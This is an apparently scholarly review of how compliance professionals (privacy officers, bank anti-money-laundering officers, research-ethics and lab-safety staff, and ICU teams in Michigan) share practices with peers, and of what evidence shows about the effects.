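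The legal duty to appoint a privacy officer doesn't fully explain the influence of German officers. One of them guessed that more than half of companies had no internal officer, because regulators seldom enforced the rule and the fines were too small to matter. The interviewees said their influence had grown recently, although the statute had not changed, because breaches and scandals at well-known companies had frightened executives. Works councils, elected employee bodies with a legal say in how employers use staff data, also kept raising the subject of privacy.

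French and Spanish data protection laws were built on the same European directive as Germany's, but privacy officers in French and Spanish companies were much weaker. The French regulator, the CNIL, had traditionally decided what privacy required, largely through rules on registering databases. Experts had picked out the French companies in the study as leaders, yet more than a third still had no single privacy officer or had created the post only very recently. Spanish officers were generally lawyers who told the business units what they could and could not do. One said of the Spanish regulator that "they only act as police".

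The officers also differed on whether they complied with the law. German officers were confident that they did, while French and Spanish officers often said that full compliance was impossible. A French officer who had experience of all four countries thought the two groups meant different things by compliance, which one can see "as a process or as the outcomes". If German officers felt compliant because they had a good process, their confidence is weak evidence about what happened to people's data, and the comparison as a whole is less reliable.

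The French companies were changing quickly, and the regulator had a lot to do with it. In 2010 the CNIL publicly reprimanded a private tutoring company, Acadomia. One officer used the case to warn the chief executive of another firm about the risk to its reputation, and got money for automatic audits and for pop-up messages in the fields where staff type comments about people. A pop-up that appears when an employee starts to write about a customer's health is a small substantive practice, and the officer attributed it to fear of a public penalty, without mentioning peers.

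### Two views of endogeneity

Bamberger and Mulligan draw on the same literature as Edelman but discuss endogeneity much more hopefully. They call privacy endogenous where a company's own expertise helps determine what the rules mean, as in Germany and the United States, and exogenous where a regulator decides what the rules mean and the company follows them, as in France and Spain. A company needs a senior person who understands privacy if it has to work out for itself what the rules require, but not if it only has to register its databases.

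Bamberger and Mulligan are hopeful about what they call the "managerialization" of privacy, by which they mean that product managers take responsibility for privacy from the start of a project instead of waiting for a lawyer to object after the product is built. Edelman used the term for the recasting of legal rights as good management. Both can happen in the same office, because a product team that treats privacy as its own responsibility can fix problems early or decide that there are none.

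The hopeful view depends on outsiders who can challenge the company's interpretation. Bamberger and Mulligan name works councils in Germany and advocates in the United States, and they are suspicious of arrangements without such outsiders. This condition seems right, but it isn't always met. A works council represents employees, so it has less reason to fight over customers' data. American advocates can complain to the FTC only about practices they know about.

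In interviews reported in Mulligan and Bamberger's *The Modern Privacy Function*, privacy officers in American federal agencies said that independence could shut them out of the projects they were supposed to influence. "You can't get in the tent if you are totally independent," one said. Everyday privacy work needs people the project team trusts, and Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a law requiring a chief privacy officer would produce such people on its own.

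### The people who build the products

In *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) started from the privacy officers' accounts and interviewed people in less senior roles. These were engineers, programmers and others who design technology products, as well as lawyers at private firms who draft privacy notices for clients. They tended to understand privacy narrowly and barely considered it in design decisions. Waldman attributes this partly to vague law, partly to how companies organise design work and partly to the designers' own habits and experience.

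An officer and an engineer could easily give such different accounts. A chief privacy officer might come back from a meeting with her counterparts convinced that the company should delete location records after a week. She writes a policy, the lawyers approve it, and she truthfully describes it to a researcher. But if the programmer who builds the database thinks privacy means keeping hackers out, the programmer will encrypt the records well but won't delete them after a week.

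Waldman later argued that privacy law is developing as Edelman said employment law had. In his account, specialists treat privacy law's ambiguous, largely procedural rules mainly as a risk to the company. Regulators and courts begin to accept policies, impact assessments, training and privacy officers as compliance, although users may be no better protected. On this view the position of chief privacy officer, which Bamberger and Mulligan regard as the main channel for better practice, can be a symbolic structure.

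The two sides interviewed different people, so both may be right. Bamberger and Mulligan mostly heard from admired officers at large companies, who were describing programmes they had built themselves. An engineer has less stake in a programme's reputation but sees only part of it, and may not know that a privacy reviewer changed the design before it reached the team. Neither set of interviewees is a random sample. Privacy programmes may reach engineers at a few leading companies but not at most others.

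Engineers seem to be a better source than privacy officers on whether the officers' norms change the work, because engineers do the work, though officers are the better source on where the norms come from. A stronger test would choose companies at random, ask each privacy officer how long the company keeps a particular kind of record, and check the answer against the database. The companies would have to agree to give researchers access.

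Neither project measured harm. Bamberger and Mulligan write that their research was not designed to determine how well any company or country protects privacy. That would require counting harms to people, such as how often employees look up an ex-partner's records or how many customers lose money after a leak. Reported breaches, like reported injuries, are a poor substitute for these counts.

The closest thing to evidence of an outcome is a story about Yahoo that Bamberger and Mulligan told Solove. In 2004 the company gave the Chinese authorities information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. They argue that the law had not changed in between, but that Yahoo had given its privacy staff more resources and set up a programme on business and human rights.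 Yahoo had also faced lawsuits and a congressional hearing at which its leaders were called moral "pygmies". That experience could have made the company more willing to resist the government's demands even without more privacy staff.

### What employers ask for now

Most of this evidence predates the GDPR, but in the summer of 2025 Yener and colleagues collected 1,143 American privacy job advertisements from LinkedIn and Indeed and used software to count what employers asked for. The advertisements fell into 22 families of job titles, and the most common, privacy counsel, accounted for only 59 advertisements.

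The certificates are the clearest sign of professional influence. The IAPP's main qualification in privacy law came up 373 times, its certificate for managers 251 times and its certificate for technologists 169 times. Officers who study for the same exams can end up with similar programmes without any informal contact.

The GDPR came up 594 times, more often than any American law, although all the jobs were in the United States. In 2013 Bamberger and Mulligan had stressed that privacy seals and impact assessments were spreading the other way, from American companies to Europe, through professional networks. Networks may have carried knowledge of the GDPR back to the United States, but a simpler explanation is that the regulation applies to American companies that sell to Europeans, so those companies need someone who understands it.

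Employers asked for communication skills 1,030 times. Privacy impact assessments appeared in 107 advertisements, and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a company use data while exposing less about each person, appeared in 35. These counts suggest a profession that advises and documents more than it rebuilds products, which fits what Waldman heard from engineers. The evidence is weak, though, because employers ask for communication skills in almost any office job, some technical work is done under non-technical titles, and an advertisement is a poor guide to the daily work.

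Artificial intelligence appeared in 51% of the advertisements and in 68 job titles, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Yener and colleagues had no comparison group of other professional jobs, so the figure may partly reflect how often employers of all kinds now mention AI. But surveys they cite suggest that privacy officers have real responsibility for it. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 55% of privacy departments were directly responsible for AI governance (the rules and oversight for a company's AI systems), and 69% of chief privacy officers had some duty to oversee AI. In a 2025 survey by the compliance software company TrustArc, 47% of privacy teams named AI as their biggest challenge.

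Both organisations sell products or services to worried privacy officers, and the people who answer such surveys are probably more engaged than the average officer. Still, both the surveys and the advertisements suggest that companies are adding AI to existing jobs as well as hiring specialists. The IAPP now offers a certificate in AI governance, but it appeared only 16 times in the advertisements. Employers seem to be making privacy staff responsible for AI faster than they are asking for evidence that those staff know much about it.

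## Anti-money-laundering officers in Belgian and French banks

Privacy officers mostly exchange advice about rules. Anti-money-laundering officers, who look for criminals' money passing through a bank, do this too, but they also call counterparts at rival banks to ask about particular customers. A warning from a counterpart can change what a bank does the same day, and the customer will probably never learn of the warning.

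Researchers asked officers about these calls in two projects. *Between the hammer and the anvil* (Verhage 2008) reports a 2007 survey of 74 Belgian officers, done for a doctorate at Ghent University. Verhage then did 32 interviews with officers, police, regulators and firms that sell compliance services. *Great expectations but little evidence* (Verhage 2017) adds interviews from 2015 with 12 officers at small and large banks. In France, *Les banques, sentinelles de l'anti-blanchiment* (Favarel-Garrigues, Godefroy and Lascoumes 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews, most of them with officers and some of them in Switzerland. The interviews date from about 2006, when the profession was still new.

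Verhage found some of the earlier interviewees by asking others for names, so the sample over-represents well-connected people, as the sample in the privacy interviews did. The 2015 officers were selected at random, but there were only 12 of them.

### The job

Money laundering means moving or disguising the proceeds of crime to hide where they came from. A bank has to identify its customers, rate the risk each one poses and watch for payments that are unusual for them. Counter staff pass on anything that looks odd, and software raises further alerts. The anti-money-laundering officer investigates and reports suspicious cases to the state financial intelligence unit, Tracfin in France or CTIF-CFI in Belgium. The unit sends the more serious cases to a prosecutor.

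If the owner of a small garage starts depositing €8,000 in cash every week, he may be selling more cars, hiding income from the tax office or laundering money for a drug dealer. The bank's compliance officer can see the deposits but not the owner's police record, and the rules are vague about what counts as suspicious. One Belgian officer told Verhage that when the banks asked the financial intelligence unit to define its warning signs, the unit replied that it had taken them from the banks' own reports.

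If the officer reports the garage owner, she will probably not hear the outcome. In 2007 the Belgian unit's regular feedback was a quarterly list of the cases it had dropped. About 80% of the officers in the survey said that banks and police exchanged too little information. Officers who get no results to learn from have a strong reason to consult one another.

### Calls between rival banks

One French officer said that people in the profession phone each other a lot, to ask what to do about a problem or whether the other person knows a certain customer. Another had about twenty counterparts to call. A third said that contacts at other banks could settle a doubt about a person or a payment within the hour, and admitted that officers were not supposed to do this. One officer's bank did not normally volunteer information about a customer, but it answered when another bank asked. When one case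 involved three banks, their officers sorted it out over lunch.

Verhage also found a lot of informal cooperation between Belgian banks, whose compliance officers are a small community. In the 2007 survey, a fellow officer's advice was an important reason for filing a report, though it ranked behind the customer's record and the amount of money. This is better evidence that contact between officers changes decisions than anything in the privacy interviews. But the officers were describing their own reasons, and the survey doesn't show how often a colleague's advice changed the decision.

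Officers trust each other partly because they do not feel like competitors. Their banks compete for customers, but the officers have the same duties and the same trouble interpreting the law. They also meet often. France had no real professional association of compliance officers, but about fifteen officers from the main banking groups met every month in a committee of the banking federation. Others met on training courses or in clubs for users of the same screening software. Some bankers were warier of colleagues who had come from the police because they suspected them of telling old friends too much.

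The law restricts these calls. French banks owe their customers professional secrecy. The EU's 2005 directive on money laundering, which Belgium put into national law in 2010, forbids a bank to reveal that it has reported a customer, although two banks may discuss a report if they share both the customer and the transaction. One Belgian officer told Verhage in 2015 that the bank would contact a prospective customer's former bank to ask why the customer had left and whether there was a file. Asking this seems to go beyond the exception. Verhage notes that such exchanges were not always officially allowed, but that officers now talked about them openly.

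A call like this can stop the garage owner from taking his cash to the bank across the road after one bank closes his account. Belgian officers called such moves "bank shopping" and wanted a shared blacklist to prevent them. But if the first bank was wrong about him, the call spreads the mistake, and he can't correct a mistake he doesn't know about. Neither project counted how many calls led to a report or a refused account, or how many of the warnings were justified.

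### Calls to the police

Most of the French officers admitted to unofficial relations with the police. One spoke to them several times a week, another about once a month. Officers could learn whether the police knew a customer, and in return they told the police about accounts, but neither side could cite what it had learned. Sometimes the police asked an officer to hold back a report for 48 hours while they followed the customer, which was awkward for the officer because reporting was a legal duty.

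Several officers had not expected such contacts. One recalled being petrified when the domestic intelligence service called. Some had inherited the contacts from a predecessor. Banks also hired former police officers and magistrates, and one consultant thought that senior managers hired them more for their old networks than to catch launderers.

In Belgium only a minority of officers exchanged information with the police, and they relied on personal contacts or years of cooperation. Verhage suggests that Belgian officers, unlike the French, had no former colleagues in law enforcement to call. That fits the idea that people who change jobs create ties between organisations, but France and Belgium differ in other ways, and a few Belgian officers did have a police or judicial background. The French study *Reluctant partners* concludes that routine contact between banks and law enforcement was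 the main concrete result of two decades of policy against money laundering.

### Certificates and files

Officers also learn record-keeping from one another. These habits can spread much further than warnings, because any bank can use a good form, while a warning about the garage owner is useful only to a bank he approaches.

Tsingou (2018), in *New Governors on the Block*, studied the profession through 41 interviews in Europe, the United States, Hong Kong and China, and by attending three of its conferences. The Association of Certified Anti-Money Laundering Specialists, founded in 2002, had about 45,000 members by 2017, up from about 20,000 at the start of the decade. Employers usually pay for its certificate, which officers regard as important for promotion and for moving to another bank. The association's training includes model documents for tracking suspicious activity and model structures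 for a compliance department.

Conference speakers almost always repeated the rule "if it isn't written down, it didn't happen". They talked as if banks should accept no risk at all, but in the question sessions officers also discussed how to protect themselves from blame, which is understandable given their personal liability. Tsingou attended the association's events, so these observations describe its members better than they describe officers who never go.

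Favarel-Garrigues and colleagues attribute the similarity of French banks' programmes to training and software as well as professional networks, so contact between officers is again only part of the explanation. One trainer taught staff at so many levels that a class at one bank included two social workers and a cook.

Some of these habits turn into requirements. Suppose an officer sets up a quality-assurance programme that the rules don't require, and a bank examiner praises it in a written report. The bank can't then drop it without a penalty, and the examiner may ask other banks for the same thing. Tsingou calls this regulatory creep. It closely resembles Edelman's legal endogeneity, with bank examiners in place of judges. American regulators and bankers described the process to Tsingou, but nobody has measured whether the extra programmes catch more launderers.

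Training that teaches officers to avoid all risk can also lead banks to close customers' accounts. Under international guidance, banks should weigh risks and concentrate on the serious ones. But examiners give an officer no credit for the best risk model, and any failure, however small, counts against her. Tsingou found that officers therefore strongly preferred "de-risking", which usually means dropping or refusing customers who look risky. An honest garage owner who handles a lot of cash could lose his account this way.

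### Defensive reporting

Defensive reporting means reporting a customer mainly to protect the bank, and Verhage compares such a report to an umbrella. If a garage owner turns out to be a launderer, a bank that did not report him may face a fine. The officer may therefore report him even if she thinks he is probably honest.

This could lead banks to flood the unit with reports, but the Belgian officers described themselves as selective. Half said that a suspicion had to be "very serious" before they would report it, and almost all denied that compliance was just a way of covering themselves. Yet all agreed that the bank's good reputation came first.

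A bank can also protect itself with an impressive system that reports very little. One Belgian officer pointed out that officers could ask the IT department for 20 alerts a day, or set the thresholds so high that there were none, and still say the bank had processed everything.

Favarel-Garrigues and colleagues describe French banks in similar terms, borrowing the phrase "defendable compliance" from the criminologist Richard Ericson. Banks spent heavily on staff and software partly to show that they were doing something. One French officer said that the bank had to look clean to its supervisor and that nobody cared about the content. The officer said that in practice the system found small-time drug dealers, whom the bank didn't want as customers anyway.

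Governments can make defensive reporting worse. In 2007 the Belgian government introduced 13 signs of serious tax fraud and insisted that banks report any case that showed even one. It pointed to the much higher number of reports in the Netherlands, although the Dutch had by then largely given up fixed criteria. In Verhage's survey, 30 officers wanted more specific criteria and 14 wanted more discretion. Specific criteria reduce an officer's responsibility, but opponents expected launderers to learn and avoid them.

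Even when an officer spots a problem, the bank may not act on it. At BNP Paribas, compliance staff raised alarms from 2004 about payments involving countries under American sanctions. The bank kept processing them, and the payments came to more than $8.8 billion. Some Belgian officers said in 2015 that the American case against BNP Paribas had made banks more aware of why they needed a compliance department. Most said their budgets had grown and the rules now came before commercial goals.

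### What came of the reports

Verhage's *The holy grail of money laundering statistics* follows Belgian reports of suspected money laundering from the bank to the courtroom. Belgium's financial intelligence unit received 11,234 reports in 2004 and 15,554 in 2008, mostly from banks and exchange offices. It merges related reports into files, and it sent prosecutors 664 files in 2004, 1,166 in 2007 and 937 in 2008. Of the 10,146 files it sent between 1993 and 2008, 1,209, or about 12%, led to a conviction. Brussels prosecutors received about a third of the files and dropped 71% of those.

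Verhage sees the fall in 2008 as a possible sign that more reporting doesn't make the system more effective, but the figures are inconclusive. From 2004 to 2008, the number of files sent to prosecutors rose by 41%, about as much as the number of reports, which rose by 38%. In 2008 the unit also had more than 2,600 unfinished files, some of which it may have sent on later. The 12% conviction rate is probably too low, because courts had had little time to deal with the most recent files.

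Even a better conviction rate would show only part of the effect, because some launderers may have moved their money outside banks, and nobody knows how many. Drug prices offer an indirect check, since they should rise if laundering becomes more expensive. United Nations figures show that cocaine and heroin prices have fallen worldwide since 1990. But the economist Peter Reuter expected tighter controls to have little or no effect on the price of cocaine, so falling prices don't rule out a modest success.

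The statistics also can't show whether officers' calls to each other help. If colleagues' warnings are sound, prosecutors should drop a smaller share of the cases that began with one. To test this, researchers would need to know what prompted each report. The unit declined to give Verhage its raw data, and banks are unlikely to record that a report began with a call, because such calls are not supposed to happen.

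### From phone calls to platforms

Belgian officers wanted more formal ways to exchange information so that banks could identify suspect customers, and groups of them, earlier. In 2020 five Dutch banks, including ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, tried this on a large scale by setting up Transactie Monitoring Nederland, a joint company that searched their business customers' payments for patterns no single bank could see. Codes replaced the customers' names. The system examined the payments of businesses that nobody suspected, whereas officers who phone each other discuss somebody at least one of them already suspects.

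In 2024 the Dutch banks announced they would end the joint monitoring in that form, because new EU rules would largely restrict it to higher-risk customers. The EU had adopted these rules on 31 May that year, along with another regulation. That regulation established a European anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, as Transparency International France notes.

The rules on sharing apply from 10 July 2027. Until then, national law governs what a Belgian or French bank may tell a rival. From then on, banks will be able to exchange information about higher-risk customers within partnerships they have notified to their supervisors. They will have to record what they share and assess another bank's information for themselves before acting on it. A customer like the garage owner would then have more protection from a mistaken warning than he has when two officers settle his case by phone.

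## University staff who oversee research ethics and laboratory safety

Administrators of American research ethics boards ask many of their questions on a mailing list, and some messages from 2000 are still online. Anti-money-laundering officers, by contrast, leave few traces when they phone each other about a customer. Researchers have watched university laboratory safety staff at work for years. A scientist who draws blood from volunteers needs the ethics office's approval beforehand and must follow the safety staff's rules when disposing of the blood.

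### From professors to professional staff

An institutional review board, or ethics board, decides whether a study on people may go ahead. Congress passed the law behind these boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers deceived poor Black men about their syphilis and withheld penicillin from them. For about the next 25 years, unpaid professors ran most boards with a clerk's help. Babb, in *Regulating Human Research* (2020), calls this the "era of approximate compliance", because the professors took the ethics seriously but often paid little attention to the details of the regulations. Babb, a sociologist, sat on Boston College's board and interviewed more than fifty people, most of them current or former administrators.

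The era ended in the late 1990s, when research scandals led federal officials to penalise several prominent institutions. In 2001, they halted almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University for several days after Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study. But they never fully explained what an ethics board had to do to comply. When Babb visited the federal office in charge, it had 22 employees to oversee more than ten thousand boards. The office usually investigates only when it hears of a problem, and it can't set formal precedents.

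Universities responded by adopting the most conservative reading of the regulations, which Babb calls "hypercompliance", and by hiring people who knew them well. In a 2007 survey, more than half of the ethics offices had at least three full-time staff. The median academic medical centre spent $781,224 a year on its board. Staff now decide whether a study is exempt from the regulations and tell researchers what to change before the board sees an application, though professors still vote on the risky studies.

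Babb attributes the change to how federal officials check compliance. An employer accused of discrimination can point a judge to a grievance procedure as a sign of good faith, but an ethics office has to show inspectors that it followed every required step in each of thousands of decisions. This requires meticulous records, which full-time staff keep better than professors do. The records are also expensive to keep, so ethics offices bought software and sent some studies to commercial boards. The largest of these boards charged $1,864 per study in 2018, plus $1,076 for each lead researcher.

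Babb convincingly explains why the staff keep so many records, but the federal crackdown may account for less of the hiring than Babb suggests. Edward Dove, in a review for Jotwell, says that full-time staff also largely run the ethics boards in Canada, and that Australia may be similar. Dove is relying on personal experience, but both countries have local boards much like the American ones, so having local boards may be part of the reason staff run them. Dove found that committee members still play the central role in Britain's health service, which has a national system.

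### What administrators asked each other

Ethics administrators have many chances to meet. Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research (PRIM&R), a nonprofit association, trains and certifies them and holds conferences, and a separate body accredits whole ethics programmes. In St. Louis, staff from research universities, hospitals and a chiropractic college have met four times a year to discuss common problems, according to *Regional consortium gives IRBs venue for information*. Babb thinks standards spread partly because professionals like to borrow widely accepted practices, and partly through accreditation and competition from commercial boards. But all the boards feared the same regulator, so they could have become cautious without any contact with one another.

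The mailing list is a rare record of the contact itself. In March 2000, administrators argued about studies, such as many surveys, that the federal rules exempt because they carry little risk. One thought that "prudent institutions" should still put these studies through a shortened review. Another replied that the federal consent requirements did not apply to such studies, and that an overworked board should spend its time on riskier research. A message on the same archived page, *Transfer of protocols to new institution* (2000), cites a federal survey of 394 boards, in which fewer than half used any given exemption, except the one for taste tests. The crackdown had begun only about two years earlier, so some of this caution probably predated it.

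In July 2000, in a discussion archived as *Humanitarian Device Use*, someone at a hospital asked about a surgical glue that regulators allowed for a small number of patients. The hospital's board had to approve the glue but could decide for itself whether patients should sign a consent form. One person replied that a surgeon would be a fool not to have a form, because it would offer protection in a lawsuit. Another said that their board expected the surgeon to explain the glue and its risks, which is what the patient needs, but did not ask for written proof. An administrator reading the replies could have adopted either practice.

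Many of the other messages were practical. One administrator asked for copies of other boards' approval forms, and the chair of another board asked how others documented the training of board members and researchers. A third person, hoping to justify a raise, asked what boards paid their chairs. One hospital paid its chair nothing, while a university paid about $50,000 a year plus a bonus. In the same few days, people on the list debated whether it was ethical to give a patient with high blood pressure a placebo when a proven drug existed.

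These pages cover only a few days. In that time the same list carried both ethical argument and requests for templates, but the pages don't show who, if anyone, changed a form or a decision after reading a reply. PRIM&R took over as the list's host in 2012 and kept its independent moderator, according to Lowrance (2012). The ethics office at UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, recommends the list to researchers but warns that not everything on it is correct.

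Contact with peers can also make an administrator less rigid. Pyle (2013), a former administrator at Rutgers University, met counterparts at PRIM&R's conferences and was "often pleasantly surprised" by how differently they complied with the same regulations. Pyle concluded that the regulations were designed to give institutions a lot of discretion. Babb describes a later movement among administrators for more flexibility, which gave some sociologists and anthropologists relief from rules written with medical experiments in mind. The historian Zachary Schrag, reviewing Babb's book in AAUP's *Outsourcing Ethics*, explains that when several universities together try reviewing ongoing studies every two years instead of every year, each is less exposed if the regulator objects.

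### The revised federal rule

Federal officials tried to reduce the paperwork with a revised rule, which most institutions had to follow from January 2019. The rule exempts more kinds of low-risk study and ends the yearly review for most other low-risk ones. It also excludes oral history and journalism from the regulations. Officials had proposed an online tool to let researchers find out for themselves whether a study was exempt, but they left it out of the final version.

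Schrag calls the changes modest and thinks a bigger reform failed because the existing system suits so many groups, from drug companies to administrators. Babb also sees no major departure from the old system. An exemption saves a researcher little work if the university still requires an application. The University of Kentucky now has an AI tool that screens applications for exempt studies, so researchers there evidently still file them.

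The rule also added a requirement that consent forms begin with a short summary of the key information, so that people can understand what they are agreeing to. It was unclear what belonged in the summary, and federal agencies were still working on guidance five years later. PRIM&R and the accrediting body sent them joint comments in April 2024. As with the Civil Rights Act, professionals had a vague requirement to interpret. This evidence is scattered, though, and measuring the effect would require comparing the hours that offices and researchers spent on each study before and after 2019.

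### Whether participants became safer

Babb thinks that the system protects participants, mainly because medical research has had no apparent scandals in recent decades. Schrag disagrees and notes that some participants have died in trials this century. In another case, trials took place in a dirty, overcrowded facility, and the spouse of a company executive owned the board that oversaw them.

Neither argument settles the question. Scandals depend on what journalists find out. A handful of deaths means little without knowing how many people took part and how many would have died under the old boards, and nobody in this exchange can make that comparison.

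More careful records may not make research more ethical. Whether researchers treat participants well depends heavily on the circumstances, so a checklist is a poor way to judge it. Some sociologists argue that ethics boards therefore often replace a profession's ethical judgement with a bureaucratic version. For example, a volunteer may sign a perfect consent form for a blood test and still believe that the study will treat her illness. Whoever explains the study to her could correct her, but the office that approved the form will not hear about the mistake.

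This caution also hinders research. Administrators told Babb that they felt obliged to help their institutions avoid bad headlines. As a graduate student in the 1990s, Babb travelled to a semi-authoritarian country and quoted professionals by name about government policy. Babb doubts that a student could get approval for this today.

### What can go down the drain

Huising and Silbey (2011), in *Governing the gap*, studied laboratory safety staff at a large American research university they call Eastern. With a team of ethnographers, they attended meetings and spent time in laboratories from 2001 to 2007.

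In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Both the agency and Eastern regarded all but one as minor, and Eastern had no record of a spill or toxic emission. The agency's main complaint was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. Eastern avoided going to court by agreeing to build a safety management system, with a coordinator for each department or group of small departments.

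The coordinators had worked in laboratories but were not experts on hazards, and the university's hazard specialists mostly ignored them. One item on the official checklist was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use," but the checklist didn't define "stored appropriately" or "not in use." An administrator set up weekly meetings where the coordinators could complain about difficult professors, but within half an hour of the first one starting, they were comparing problems.

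One of those problems began when a researcher asked what could go down the drain. The coordinators had heard conflicting answers, including from one specialist who told them to sterilise animal blood with bleach but also said that bleach could not go down the drain. A coordinator's spouse said that a 10% bleach solution was strong enough. Laboratories were soaking blood for anywhere from one to thirty minutes. After searching online and talking to specialists again, the coordinators settled on twenty minutes.

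Then one of them noticed small sinks inside the fume hoods, the ventilated cabinets where scientists handle dangerous materials. Scientists were pouring chemical waste into the sinks and said that a system in the basement purified it. One coordinator called this "alchemy in the basement". The specialists were reluctant to discuss plumbing, so a coordinator with a contact in the facilities department went to find out.

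The scientists' belief had once been true. One old building had a treatment facility, and some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. Over 40 years, renovations removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists who moved to buildings without working tanks kept pouring chemicals down the drain, and they passed the habit on to their students and colleagues.

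The coordinators wanted one simple rule, so they pushed the specialists into producing a sticker that is now posted above laboratory sinks. It lists 11 categories of substance that may go down the drain, and scientists must bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that this one would create more waste. The coordinators accepted the extra waste because they thought people would follow a simple rule more reliably, and they planned to make exceptions where a laboratory had working equipment.

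Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. Staff stay in close touch with each other and with the people who do the work, and keep practice near the legal standard without expecting a perfect match. A sticker that the scientist sees while holding the flask is harder to ignore than a policy in a binder. But Huising and Silbey don't report how often scientists obeyed the sticker, and they could not show a reduction in harm because no spills had been recorded beforehand. When the EPA returned in the seventh year, it declared Eastern compliant but acknowledged that some rules were not always followed perfectly.

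The coordinators' ties were mostly with people with the same employer. They also consulted safety staff at other universities and at their previous workplaces, but the study doesn't report what they learned there. The study is therefore good evidence of what regular contact between people in the same job can do, but weak evidence about networks between organisations.

Huising and Silbey think the approach needs the threat of outside inspection, unscheduled time and managers who leave staff alone. Eastern's coordinators had all three. A coordinator with a full schedule could not have spent weeks tracing pipes. Some coordinators never joined the group, so these conditions did not guarantee that staff would adopt the approach.

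### Inspectors as threats and allies

Gray and Silbey (2014), in *Governing Inside the Organization*, compared the university laboratories with a Canadian steel plant, where Gray worked for five months, and with trucking, based on interviews with 158 drivers. They found that people see inspectors as a threat, an ally or an obstacle, depending on expertise, independence and how often they meet.

Frontline workers mostly saw regulators as a threat. When Gray arrived at the plant on the day of a tour, he found guards on all the machines and no oil on the floor. By the next day the guards were off again. One worker had signed forms saying he had received safety training when he hadn't. At the university, staff sometimes cleaned up so frantically before inspections that they caused accidents. They occasionally poured chemicals that react with each other into one container, which produced noxious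 fumes and sometimes small explosions.

Professors, who were independent and rarely met inspectors, tended to see safety rules as an obstacle. One asked what the requirement to cap every jar meant, since some acids explode if the cap is tight.

Eastern's safety managers met the EPA's lawyers often and came to see them as allies. Outside the compulsory meetings, they discussed the agency's requirements, joked about arrogant professors and swapped stories about how other universities were coping. The lawyers would not tell the managers what to do, but did tell them what other institutions had tried and which procedures worked better. Eastern therefore learned about its peers partly through the regulator, which hears from many universities. Eastern's own lawyer, who seldom met the agency's staff, treated them as the enemy throughout.

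Gray and Silbey hypothesise a link between these attitudes and actual compliance. They also warn that friendly relations can turn into regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the organisations it oversees.

### Distance from the hazard

The safety coordinators could walk into a laboratory and see what went into the sink. Ethics administrators usually work from an application and a consent form, and the harm they are supposed to prevent happens elsewhere, perhaps months later. This may be why the coordinators' questions to each other turned to the plumbing, while the ethics administrators often asked each other for forms. If so, peers pass on more useful advice when they can see for themselves whether it works.

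In March 2000 someone on the mailing list asked about sending an ethics board representative to watch doctors explain studies to patients. The worry was that doctors would behave better with an observer in the room, and that the observer might damage the patient's trust. One suggestion was that a nurse already in the room could fill in a short evaluation, which would add paperwork but record what the patient was told.

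Being close to the hazard is not enough, however, since the technicians who mixed the wrong chemicals before an inspection were as close as anyone. Eastern's specialists had visited laboratories for decades and knew that the drains differed, but they advised each laboratory separately without explaining why, so the belief in the basement system persisted. The coordinators found the mistake by comparing notes across departments.

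The two studies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of distance. Ethics inspectors look for a complete record of every decision, whereas the EPA accepted some lapses as long as Eastern could detect and correct them. That difference alone could explain much of the ethics offices' paperwork. Babb relied largely on interviews with administrators, who tend to talk about regulations, while Huising and Silbey's team watched people work. Observers in an ethics office might find staff solving problems as inventively as the coordinators did.

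Eastern was also an unusually favourable case, with committed leaders and plenty of money. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (2013), a later paper by Huising and Silbey, describes academic laboratories as places that often escape rules, because professors have high status and outsiders can't easily follow the science. A fairer test of distance would compare ethics offices that send staff to talk to participants with offices that review only documents, by asking participants in both groups what they thought they had agreed to.

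## Intensive care units in Michigan and the attempts to repeat their result

From 2003, doctors and nurses in Michigan's intensive care units worked together to prevent one kind of infection. They were not compliance officers, but this report includes them because their hospitals recorded infections as the units changed how they worked. The studies of privacy officers and ethics boards couldn't show whether anyone was safer.

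The infections come from central venous catheters, thin tubes that doctors put into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids. Bacteria can get into the blood through the tube. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) estimated in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* that these catheters caused 80,000 bloodstream infections a year in American intensive care units, and that up to 28,000 patients died as a result.

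### Five steps and a nurse with a checklist

In October 2003, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Michigan's hospital association invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit to join the Keystone ICU project. A federal research agency paid for most of it. The project asked doctors to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers such as a gown and drapes, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the vein in the groin if possible, and remove the catheter once the patient no longer needed it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended all five steps, so the difficulty was getting people to follow them every time.

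Each unit put the supplies on one cart so that nobody would skip a step because an item was stored elsewhere. Units wrote their own checklists but had to keep the main points. A nurse watched each insertion with the checklist and could stop a doctor who missed a step, except in an emergency. Infection-control staff, who worked separately from the intensive care teams, counted infections every month. Each unit then saw its own rate beside the rates of the other units, which were not named.

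The project leaders also made sure the units talked to each other. They began with weekly conference calls that drew hundreds of people, then held calls once or twice a month and a workshop every six months. Units also took on a broader safety programme, pairing with a senior executive and trying to learn from one mistake a month.

One early change had little to do with peers. When the project began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included the antiseptic chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The project's leaders wrote to the chief executives to explain the evidence and ask them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it. The two counts measure slightly different things, but the letters evidently got the antiseptic into many hospitals quickly.

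### The fall in infections

Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 reported usable data. The researchers measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days, counting each day a patient had a catheter as one catheter-day. The mean rate fell from 7.7 before the change to 2.3 in the first three months after it, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there.

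The median of zero doesn't mean that half the units had eliminated the infections. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in three months, so at a rate of 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days it would average 0.7 infections a quarter and have none in about half of its quarters. A few units with very high rates also account for much of the high starting mean. The researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for hospital size and teaching status, estimates a 66% fall, which is still very large.

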